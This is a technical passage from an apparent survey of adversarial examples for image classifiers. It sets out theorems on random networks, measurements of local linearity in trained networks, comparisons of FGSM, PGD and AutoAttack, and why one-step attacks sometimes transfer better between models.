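In experiments, random networks behave this way at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 network-input pairs at each size and looked for the smallest |η| below 20 that flipped the sign. For networks with one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found one every time.

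### Counting switched ReLU units

For ReLU units, whose Hessian is zero between kinks, the proof instead bounds how many units switch on or off. A unit's input wₗᵀx has a typical size of 1, and a step of length R changes it by about R/√d, so only units whose inputs are already close to zero can switch.

With 3,072 inputs and a step of length 1, chosen in advance and perpendicular to x, about 0.57% of the units switch on or off. Each switch adds or removes a vector of length about 1/√k from the gradient. These vectors point in nearly random directions, so together they change the gradient by about √0.0057 = 0.076, or roughly a tenth of its length. In a network with 100,000 hidden units, the step crosses about 570 kinks, yet the function stays close to linear.

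As in the smooth case, the bound has to hold for every step the attacker might choose. Bubeck and colleagues cover the neighbourhood of x with a fine grid, bound the change in the gradient at every grid point, and then bound how much the gradient can vary between grid points. It barely varies there if the activation is smooth, but with ReLU units it can jump however fine the grid is. They show that at most 4d units switch within any gap between grid points, and that no set of 4d units can change the gradient by more than about √(d/k), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is small only if the network has many more hidden units (k) than inputs (d), so the ReLU theorem needs k to exceed d log²d. Daniely and Schacham's theorem needs k to be much smaller than d, so neither theorem covers widths close to d.

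The ReLU proof also works if the attacker replaces the gradient with Σₗaₗwₗ, a direction that doesn't depend on x. To first order, a step in this direction has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step, but the same direction, with the appropriate sign, works for most inputs.

### Removing the limit on width

The grid argument fails when the number of hidden units is exponential in d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this upper limit on the number of units by showing only that f is nearly linear along the gradient. They don't need a grid because they prove nothing about other directions.

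The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same weights that determine how f responds to the step. In a two-layer network, the values ψ′(wₗᵀx) depend on each weight vector only through its component along x, so the other components are still independent Gaussians once those values are known. The gradient is therefore a small multiple of x plus a fresh Gaussian vector. Montanari and Wu repeat this kind of split to derive the joint distribution of the output before and after the step.

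Their proof gives the success rate in the limit of large networks. For ReLU units, a step of length r flips the sign with the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −r and r. This probability is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for 2 and 99% for 2.6, exactly the same as for a random linear function.

The activation only has to be continuous, non-constant and differentiable almost everywhere, with an almost everywhere continuous derivative that grows no faster than a polynomial. The scale of the inputs also matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of units that output max(0, t − 1) on input t. If x is much shorter than √d, no unit receives an input above 1, so the gradient is zero and a small step doesn't change the network's output.

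### What changes with depth

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The widths may rise and fall from layer to layer, as long as the smallest width exceeds some power of the logarithm of the largest.

The gradient of such a network is a product of weight matrices, with the inactive units removed at each layer. To compare the gradients at two inputs, the researchers change the set of active units one layer at a time. The difference becomes a sum with one term per layer, and each term contains only the units that switched in that layer. After a narrow layer, the possible activations near x occupy fewer dimensions, so the researchers bound each term using a grid at the narrowest layer so far, where it needs fewer points.

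The proof requires a network width that grows very quickly with depth. The smallest width must be at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width. Even with C = 1, two hidden layers of equal width would each need a width with almost 1,900 digits. In Bubeck and colleagues' experiments, a single step flipped every sign in networks with up to six hidden layers once d and k were large enough, although the sizes required seemed to increase with depth.

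A rough calculation for very wide networks explains the trend. If 0.57% of the units switch in every layer, the cosine of the angle between the old and new gradients is about 0.994ⁿ after n hidden layers, which is 0.97 for six layers and roughly 0.5 for 120. In a deep network, the gradient at x is as large relative to f(x) as in a shallow one, but the linear approximation based on it holds over a shorter distance.

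A very deep random network may have no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, a random ReLU network with at least d³ hidden layers of suitable width is almost constant over all inputs of equal length. Each layer brings the representations of different inputs closer together. Two inputs that start 90° apart are about 71° apart after one wide layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. Eventually every input has nearly the same representation, and f has the same sign everywhere.

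Montanari and Wu point out that this example depends on the network's output having the same sign for all inputs. If each sign covered a substantial share of the inputs, the geometry of a high-dimensional sphere would force most inputs to lie close to the boundary. Adversarial examples would then exist at any depth, but a single gradient step might not find them, because the function gets rougher as layers are added.

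### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image, so it has far fewer independent random numbers than a fully connected layer of the same size. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step also flips the output of random convolutional networks with probability at least 0.95. The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that it holds for ReLU too.

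Their proof follows the same pattern. Suppose the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the original gradient then stays above 2C/3, so a step of length 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign. The hard part is showing that a random convolution can't stretch any input by more than a constant factor. They do this with a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into small blocks that act separately on different frequencies.

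The theorems compare as follows:

| Theorem | Network | Activation | Widths | Steps | Where the gradient is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed depth | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small ones | Near x, in length only |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Smooth | Below exponential in d | One | Everywhere near x |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | ReLU | From about d log²d to exp(d^0.24) | One | Everywhere near x |
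| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed depth | ReLU | Narrowest above a power of the widest's logarithm | One | Everywhere near x |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth | Almost any | Any, if all grow with d | One | Along the step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Fixed depth, convolutional | Smooth | Limited growth between layers | One | Everywhere near x |

### Sign steps, larger losses and trained weights

These attacks all follow the gradient itself and measure the step in ℓ2, whereas FGSM follows only the signs of the gradient's entries. The result should carry over to FGSM where the gradient is stable everywhere near x. In the fully connected networks, the gradient's entries are nearly Gaussian, so a sign step changes the output by about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same ℓ2 length. Making the sign step 25% longer compensates for this. With 3,072 inputs, changing each input by about 0.06 would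 flip the output's sign in 99% of cases.

The theorems guarantee only that one step flips the prediction, not that it maximises the loss. But if the gradient is nearly constant throughout the neighbourhood, the linear approximation is accurate there, so one step is close to the best ℓ2 attack of its length. Montanari and Wu's theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't rule out a much better perturbation in another direction. The networks in all these theorems have only one output, so the gradients of rival classes can't cancel, as they did when FGSM failed in the three-class example.

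The restriction to random weights is more serious. An untrained network's output is about as large as its gradient, so the boundary is always close. Training can increase the output relative to the gradient and undo the random cancellation that keeps the gradient stable. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even from odd MNIST digits. For most images, which had length 28, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That experiment used many steps, so it doesn't test whether one step would have been enough.

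At least one theorem covers trained weights. Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 result for two-layer ReLU networks that gradient flow has trained to classify all their training data correctly. These networks are provably non-robust if the number of training examples is at most about √d, where d is the number of input values. For images with 3,072 values, that is about 55 examples.

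## How far the linear approximation holds in trained networks

The theorems on random networks reveal little about how training changes the loss surface, so most of the evidence on trained networks comes from measurement. Researchers use several measures of linearity, and a network can look almost linear by one and strongly curved by another.

### Four measures and their blind spots

Qin and colleagues define γ(ε, x) as the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget, in the same units as the loss. It is the only one of the four measures that bounds how much an attack within the budget can raise the loss, so a small γ guarantees that FGSM is close to optimal. A large γ doesn't show that FGSM is far from optimal, because some errors in the approximation make no difference to the attacker.

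The cosine between the gradients at two nearby points is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is unaffected by curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient. For example, if the gradients along a line point along it and the loss rises more and more slowly to a peak, the cosine between the starting gradient and later ones stays at 1 until the peak and is −1 just beyond it.

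The third measure divides the loss after FGSM by the loss after the best iterated attack. This comes closest to what an attacker wants to know, but it is reliable only if the iterated attack is strong. The fourth measure, which papers report most often, is the gap between the network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD. It counts only the images that one attack pushes across the decision boundary and the other doesn't, regardless of the loss on the rest.

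Three examples from earlier sections show how much the measures can disagree. For the network with one kink, the image can move only in the FGSM direction.

| Example | γ | Cosine between the image and the FGSM point | FGSM loss ÷ highest loss | FGSM changes the prediction | Best perturbation changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (s = 2, ε‖w‖₁ = 3) | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
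| Three classes with opposed rivals | 4.77 | 1 | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| Two classes with one kink | 0.59 | −1 | 0.06 | No | No |

γ is larger for logistic regression, where FGSM is optimal, than for the kinked network, where FGSM lowers the loss. The cosine is 1 both where FGSM succeeds completely and where it misses nearly all of the attainable gain, because the better perturbation lies in a direction that the cosine never samples. And the accuracy gap is zero for the kinked network, since no perturbation within the budget changes its answer.

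### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature directly in 2018. They took an 18-layer residual network trained normally on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a copy for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. This attack repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps towards the nearest boundary. Using the same starting weights helped to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. For both versions, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 random test images, using differences between gradients at points a finite distance apart.

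Only a few eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning made them much smaller. The same happened on SVHN. The softmax alone would produce only a few curved directions, since within a linear region it can bend a ten-class loss in at most nine independent directions. But the estimates come from gradients taken at points a finite distance apart, so they also include changes of slope at the kinks between linear regions.

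The gradient was partly aligned with the direction of strongest upward curvature (the top eigenvector), and more closely after fine-tuning. Over 1,000 test images, the average absolute cosine between the two was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. At a cosine of 0.43, less than a fifth of the gradient's squared length lies along the top eigenvector; at 0.90, about four fifths does. The fine-tuned network thus resembles the two-class case, in which the loss curves along the gradient, and this curvature makes the linear approximation less accurate without making another direction better than the gradient. In the original network, most of the gradient lies outside the most curved direction, which leaves more room for a better perturbation than the gradient step.

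The attack results for the two networks are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, half the standard perturbation budget.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is almost 38 points on the original network and about 4 on the fine-tuned one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe adversarially trained models as both more robust and "easier to fool", because simple attacks do about as well on them as complex ones.

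FGSM was less effective against the fine-tuned network, where accuracy under the attack rose from 38.0% to 61.0%. The gap between FGSM and PGD closed because PGD lost far more of its effectiveness. Adversarial training lowers the loss at high-loss points near each training image, and on a curved loss surface a single gradient step misses many of those points. In the three-class example, an iterated attack reaches the corner (1, −1), where the loss is 5.0, while FGSM reaches a corner where it is 0.55. Training on the first corner lowers its loss towards 0.55, which reduces PGD's advantage.

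### Why a linear loss can't rise far from a confident answer

Cross-entropy can't be negative, which also gives a simple reason why robustness and local linearity go together. Let L₀ be the loss at the image.

1. Take the FGSM step backwards, to x − ε sign(g). The linear approximation predicts a loss of L₀ − ε‖g‖₁ there.
2. The true loss at that point is at least zero and at most γ above the prediction. So ε‖g‖₁ ≤ L₀ + γ.
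3. The attainable gain is at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and therefore at most L₀ + 2γ.

The loss then can't exceed 2(L₀ + γ) anywhere within the budget. If L₀ + γ is below about 0.35, the loss stays below log 2 and no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. The cat photo's loss was 0.143, so with a γ of 0.1 its loss could not go above 0.49 and its prediction could not change.

Qin and colleagues prove a related bound on the forecast, |gᵀδ| ≤ √(2(γ + r)/p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class and r is the error of a quadratic approximation that keeps only the curvature due to the softmax. For the cat photo, with γ = 0.1 and r = 0, this limits the forecast to 0.48. The argument from non-negative loss gives a tighter limit of 0.24 and needs no assumption about r, but its limit becomes looser as L₀ grows.

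Conversely, if a network classifies an image correctly with high confidence but a small perturbation can fool it, its loss must curve within the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the view that such networks are too linear, because the softmax can make the loss curve even if the logits are perfectly linear. In logistic regression, this curvature doesn't weaken FGSM at all.

### What else widens the gap on ordinary networks

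Curvature isn't the only reason that FGSM falls behind PGD on networks with ordinary training. Lee and Chandrakasan had corrected FGSM for saturated losses, by switching to the second most likely class, and for ReLU and max-pooling units that switch during the step. With both corrections together, much of the gap disappeared on some networks. These are the differences in accuracy between FGSM and PGD at 4/255, before and after both attacks received the corrections:

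| Network and dataset | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 17.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 21.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Wide residual, SVHN | 45.7 points | 30.6 points |
| Wide residual, TinyImageNet | 17.8 points | 2.5 points |

Some of the improvement comes from the corrected FGSM's extra attempts, but a 20-point gap on an ordinary network still can't be treated as a measurement of curvature, because much of it may come from a gradient that was nearly zero or that pointed towards the wrong rival class. The SVHN network, however, still has a 30-point gap after both corrections, so one gradient at the image seems to be a poor guide there.

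### How γ depends on the training attack

In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD at 8/255 and tracked γ on the training images throughout. γ reached about 10 with one or two steps but was about 0.1 with four or more. Robust accuracy at the end of training also rose sharply between two and four steps. The test attack was much stronger than the training attacks, with 200 steps towards each incorrect class and 20 random starts.

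| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A linearisation error of 10 is very large for a ten-class loss, since any loss above 2.3 means a wrong answer. Training on weak attacks produces loss surfaces so curved that the linear approximation is useless at this budget. The approximation is good for networks trained on attacks with four or more steps. If the error, γ, is 0.1, FGSM's loss is within 0.2 of the highest loss available, so the best perturbation can make the correct class's probability at most about 18% lower than FGSM does.

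These values of γ can be consistent with the results on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, where 20 steps of PGD caused about ten percentage points more errors than FGSM. Adversarial training leaves many images with a loss close to the level at which the prediction changes, so a difference of 0.2 can be enough to change it. The values of γ may also be too low, because they come from a 50-step search that can miss the maximum, and because a network can be more linear around its training images than around new ones.

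In this experiment, increasing the training attack from 4 steps to 16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.23 points.

### Aligned gradients don't make a network robust

Gradient cosines are less closely tied to robustness than γ. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with PGD, once at ε = 0.1 and once at ε = 0.2. He then attacked both versions at ε = 0.1 and measured the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. But the second network was much more robust to attacks at ε = 0.2, where its accuracy was 68.24% and the first network's was 8.35%.

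The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the cosines and the accuracies belong to different budgets. At 0.1, where Durgule measured the cosines, the two networks had 72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy. It is then no surprise that their average losses under attack were also similar. What remains is still informative: the cosine differed by more than half a point between two networks that were about equally robust. If the loss is nearly flat, the gradient can turn a long way without giving the attacker much to gain, and a steep loss with a constant gradient can be easy to raise. The cosine measures how reliable the attacker's direction is and leaves out how much the attacker gains by following it. (The experiment covers one small architecture on one easy dataset, so the exact values may not carry over.)

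### Near-linearity at the scale of an attack

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, tried to extend the theory of random networks to trained ones. They distinguish three scales around an image. On the microscopic scale, no ReLU unit switches, so the network is exactly linear. On the macroscopic scale, its decision boundaries are very complicated. The nearest adversarial examples lie at an intermediate distance, which they call the mesoscopic scale. A network is almost linear on that scale if, for inputs of length up to √d and perturbations much shorter than √d, the gradient changes by much less than its own length.

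They prove this for a trained network with one hidden layer, in directions perpendicular to the subspace containing the training data. The theorem assumes that this subspace is linear, that only the first layer trains, and that the activation is smooth with a slope that never falls below some positive constant. The result is possible because gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random initial values. The bound on the gradient's change in those directions has nearly the same form as Bubeck and colleagues' bound for random networks, with the number of perpendicular dimensions in place of d. Adversarial perturbations are known to exist in these directions, so the theorem covers some of the steps an attacker would take. It doesn't cover directions within the data subspace,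 where training does change the weights, and real images lie only roughly in a linear subspace.

Melamed and colleagues measured α, the size of the change in the gradient divided by the gradient's original length. Unlike the cosine, α measures changes in length as well as direction. If the gradient doubles in length without turning, the cosine stays at 1, while α rises from 0 to 1. They used two robust models, a wide residual network for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet at 4/255, and moved each test image along a line in 100 small steps. In random directions, α stayed very small. In the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient very little, but the changes accumulated, and α ended up larger and varied a good deal between images.

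ImageNet images have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as CIFAR-100 images, yet the average α was nearly the same for both. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are nearly linear in adversarial directions too, because α should not grow with the dimension d. This is weak evidence because their definition of near-linearity requires α to shrink as d grows, and comparing two networks with different designs and training data can't establish a trend. The ImageNet budget was also half as large per pixel, which would tend to lower α by itself.

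They also plotted the logits along adversarial directions next to the straight lines that the linear approximation predicts, and the two mostly looked alike. But the logits looked less linear on one image where AutoAttack had failed to fool the network, and the researchers suggest that such images account for the high variance of α. If so, the average overstates how well the approximation holds on the images that are hardest to attack.

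MALT, the attack they built on this idea, gives a more practical test. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine rival classes with the highest logits. For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 budget, rivals should instead be ranked by the distance to their decision boundaries, which is the logit gap divided by the length of that gap's gradient. A rival whose logit is 5 behind but gains 5 per unit of distance is 1 unit away, while one that is only 2 behind but gains 1 per unit is 2 units away. MALT computes these distances once, at the original image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs a 100-step attack against the nine closest.

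On nine robust models, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points more than AutoAttack did, and it was about five times as fast on ImageNet. In two of the cases that AutoAttack missed, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 18th highest logit in one and the 52nd highest in the other. Gradients at the original image are therefore good enough to choose the target class, but not necessarily the whole perturbation, which MALT still uses 100 gradient steps to find.

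### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on robust models

The accuracy removed by the extra steps depends on the budget. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compared FGSM and seven-step PGD on Swin-B transformers that were robust before fine-tuning, which retrained only the last layer on Caltech256 photos. As ε increased to 32/255, the cosine between the two perturbations fell, and so did the ratio of FGSM's loss to PGD's. The perturbations were still similar at 4/255 and 8/255. Each budget had its own retrained last layer, so the budget wasn't the only difference, but the trend agrees with the Taylor series, in which the neglected terms grow faster than the linear one.

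A gap of several points is normal at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, even on networks trained with many-step attacks. Li and Yu (2022) tested 18-layer residual networks with all three attacks in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, giving PGD 50 steps and 10 restarts. One network was trained with PGD and another with TRADES, a method that trades accuracy on unaltered images against the stability of predictions under attack. Two later papers, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), report results for their own defences on larger networks.

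| Source | CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yu | PGD-trained | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| Li and Yu | TRADES | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | Wide residual, single-step training | – | 51.31% | 42.43% |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | Wide residual, rescaled activations | 63.61% | – | 50.59% |

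FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by 7 to 13 points in the three rows where the comparison is possible. For the PGD-trained network, nearly all of the difference comes from taking more gradient steps, and AutoAttack accounts for only half a point. For the 2025 network, most of the difference remains after 50 steps of PGD, which still overestimates robust accuracy by almost nine points.

Short PGD attacks also fell well short on Zhao and Bagchi's transformers. Averaged over four ways of fine-tuning with PGD, ten-step PGD left 33.1% accuracy on photos of dog breeds at 8/255, while AutoAttack left 26.4%. On flowers the figures were 47.4% and 41.5%. (The AutoAttack results come from random samples of 1,000 images, so they carry an error of a point or two.)

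The strongest current models often have no published FGSM figure, because the leaderboards don't require one. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 gives each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. As of April 2026, no known attack had brought the top entry below its AutoAttack score of 73.71%. The 75.28% that Bunzel lists for the most robust model belongs to the second entry, which adds a feature-sparsifying operator called MeanSparse to the top entry's network. A gradient attack adapted to MeanSparse had lowered that figure to 73.10%, so the model with the best AutoAttack score is not the most robust one known. On the CIFAR-100 table, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, until an adapted attack lowered it to 42.25%.

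Indirect evidence suggests that extra steps add little on these models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates several leading RobustBench models with a shortened version of AutoAttack, on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified within a few steps and more steps seldom change the result for the others. Its accuracies are only about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. However, the shortened version still takes more than one step and combines three different attacks, so this result doesn't show how well a one-step attack would do.

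### What agreement between attacks can prove

If PGD increases the loss much more than FGSM does, then FGSM missed better perturbations. A small gap doesn't prove that FGSM came close to the best perturbation, because both attacks give only lower bounds on the attainable increase, and the true maximum can be far above both.

For logistic regression, FGSM and PGD are both provably optimal. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), the two attacks gave logistic regression models identical scores to four decimal places as attack strength increased. The other models in that paper scored nearly the same under both attacks, but as the paper warns, this doesn't certify their robustness or prove either attack optimal.

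Giving PGD too few steps can produce misleading agreement. Lee and Chandrakasan trained two versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, one with no regularisation and one with excessive weight decay. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five steps of PGD left the unregularised network with 0.12% accuracy and the weight-decay network with 7.11%, which looks like a gain in robustness. With 100 steps, the accuracy of the weight-decay network also fell below 0.1%.

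More steps with the same loss may not help either. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with 20 signed gradient steps, which left 56.76% accuracy. A much longer attack on the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one left 53.96%, and targeting each incorrect class in turn left 48.79%. An evaluator who compared only the first two attacks might have concluded that stronger attacks would lower accuracy little further.

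Showing that FGSM is close to the best possible attack requires an upper bound, such as the true value of γ or a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Researchers usually rely on agreement between many different attacks instead. AutoAttack takes up to 9,727 forward and backward passes for an image that withstands all of its component attacks, compared with two for FGSM, and the MeanSparse entries show that even AutoAttack isn't always enough.

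Some evaluations still rely mainly on one-step attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test and reports that models hardened with FGSM examples resist FGSM better than undefended ones. This improvement could reflect real robustness, especially if the models are close to linear, or it could be specific to FGSM. One of Li and Yu's networks, also trained on FGSM examples, kept 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

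## Transfer to another model, where one step can do more than many

An attacker who can't compute the target network's gradients can compute a perturbation on another network, the source, and transfer it to the target. Iterated attacks can then lose their advantage over one-step attacks, because their extra steps raise the source's loss, while the attack's success depends on the target's loss.

### Estimating the damage to the target

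Let g_S and g_T be the input gradients of the source and the target at the same image. FGSM on the source gives the perturbation ε sign(g_S). Putting this into the target's linear approximation gives a predicted gain of

ε g_Tᵀ sign(g_S)

Each pixel adds ε times the size of the target's slope to the predicted gain if the two models agree on that slope's sign, and subtracts the same amount if they disagree. For target slopes of (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.07, FGSM on the target itself has a predicted gain of 0.77. If the source has the wrong sign for the second pixel, the predicted gain falls to 0.35.

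The formula includes neither the source's loss nor the size of its gradient. Doubling every component of the source's gradient would double the predicted gain on the source but leave the predicted gain on the target unchanged.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the ℓ2 version, in which the predicted gain is ε‖g_T‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is therefore the predicted gain of the transferred attack as a fraction of the predicted gain from using the target's own gradient. For FGSM, this fraction is g_Tᵀ sign(g_S)/‖g_T‖₁, which is close to the cosine if the entries of the two gradients are roughly jointly Gaussian. A cosine of 0.1 then gives about a tenth of the predicted gain. With 3,072 pixel values, random signs would typically give about 2%.

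For any perturbation δ, including one from an iterated attack, the first-order estimate of the change in the target's loss is g_Tᵀδ. This equals ‖g_T‖₂ times the ℓ2 length of δ times the cosine between δ and g_T. An iterated attack can therefore transfer worse than FGSM because its perturbation is less aligned with g_T or because it is shorter.

### Curvature that the target may not share

The usual explanation, suggested by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, is that iterated attacks overfit their direction to the source model's particular weights. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) added in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that FGSM instead "underfits", because the loss may not be linear over a large step.

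Under the quadratic approximation, the source's gradient after a perturbation δ is g_S + H_Sδ. FGSM uses only g_S, while the later steps of an iterated attack also use H_Sδ, which helps against the target only if the target's loss curves in a similar way.

Suppose the source model has the earlier wrong-corner surface, with second-order term −4δ₁δ₂, and the target model has the same gradient but only part of that curvature. The table gives the target's gain from perturbations computed on the source by FGSM and at two stages of the earlier PGD run.

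| Share of the source's curvature | FGSM, (0.5, 0.5) | 5 steps, (0.5, −0.1) | 9 steps, (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| All | −0.25 | 0.65 | 1.25 |

If the target model has none of the source model's curvature, the attacks' ranking on the target is the complete reverse of their ranking on the source. The attacks do equally well when the target has a quarter of that curvature. The overfitting explanation therefore requires the two models' curvatures to be much less similar than their gradients, which needs evidence.

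Interactions between pixels provide some indirect evidence. Two pixels interact if changing both raises the loss by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. In the quadratic approximation, the interaction between pixels a and b is H_abδ_aδ_b, which is −1 for the FGSM perturbation on the source above and +1 for the nine-step one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proves that multi-step perturbations generally have larger interactions on the source than single-step ones, and finds that perturbations with larger interactions tend to transfer worse. This is a correlation, and a perturbation's length could affect both its interactions and how well it transfers. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) therefore also compares the interactions of single-step and multi-step perturbations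 at equal ℓ2 length.

### The early experiments on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initialisations, a third with a smoother activation function, and the larger Inception v4. They perturbed 1,000 images at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The transfer rate is the share of images that the target misclassified, counting only those that the attack turned from right to wrong on the source. Between the two copies of Inception v3, the rate was 56% for FGSM, 46% for the iterated attack and 13% for an iterated attack towards the least likely class, even though this last attack fooled the source most often.

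The gap between 56% and 46% comes largely from the denominator. Over all 1,000 images, the target's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under the iterated attack. About 22% of images were probably misclassified before any attack. On that estimate, FGSM newly fooled the source on roughly 43 images in 100, of which 24 transferred, and the iterated attack did so on 56, of which 26 transferred. The iterated attack fooled both networks about as often as FGSM did, but it more often fooled only the source.

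FGSM's advantage was more robust under a stricter criterion, which counts an error only if the correct class is missing from the network's top five predictions. FGSM caused such errors on 28% of all the images, and the iterated attack did so on 17%.

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied networks and added a third attack, which gives the iterated attack momentum:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and divide it by its ℓ1 norm.
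2. Add it to a running sum of the earlier gradients, after multiplying that sum by a decay factor μ.
3. Move each pixel by ε/T according to the sign of the sum, where T is the number of steps.

With μ = 0, this is the plain iterated attack. With a larger μ, a pixel reverses direction only once its recent slopes outweigh the older ones. These are the shares of images that each attack fooled when Inception v3 was the source:

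| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Plain iterated | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterated with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Across four source models and six other target models for each, FGSM transferred better than the plain iterated attack in 22 of 24 cases, and the iterated attack with momentum transferred better than FGSM in all 24. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model, but this was true only in comparison with the iterated attacks they had tried.

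### Is the iterated perturbation just shorter?

Within the same ℓ∞ budget, iterated attacks usually change many pixels by less than the full ε that FGSM uses. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports the root-mean-square change per pixel value at ε = 16. It was around 7 for PGD and 12 for PGD with momentum, while FGSM reaches the maximum of 16. To have the same first-order effect on the target as FGSM, a PGD perturbation would need a cosine with the target's gradient about 2.3 times as large as FGSM's.

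To test whether perturbation length explains transfer, Chen and colleagues ran seven iterated optimisers on four source networks, stopped each when its root-mean-square change reached 15, and tested the perturbed inputs on nine target networks. The perturbations from almost all the optimisers then transferred about equally well. FGSM wasn't among the seven, so the experiment doesn't directly compare one step with many, but it shows that large differences in transfer between iterated attacks can disappear once their perturbations have the same length.

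Curvature is one reason iterated perturbations are short, so length and curvature are not fully separate explanations. If ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel up seven times and down three times, the pixel ends only 0.4ε from its starting value. *Looking From the Future* (2024) points out that an average of sign steps keeps its full ℓ2 length only if all the steps are identical, as they would be on a strictly linear function.

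Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, separated the two effects by varying the number of steps. Researchers often use ε/α steps of size α, just enough for a pixel to change by ε if every step moves it in the same direction. With a ResNet-50 source and ε = 16/255, taking more steps than this made the plain iterated attack transfer better, and eventually better than FGSM.

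This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that iterated attacks transfer badly because they run for too long. It also shows that transfer depends on more than the perturbation's length, since no perturbation within the budget is longer than FGSM's. The better explanation seems to be that the source and target models share a good deal of curvature, but an attack with few steps ends too early to benefit from it. If a pixel changes direction several times before settling on one, a short attack leaves it near its starting value, while a longer attack can move it to the limit of the budget.

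### Momentum, transformations and flatness in 2026

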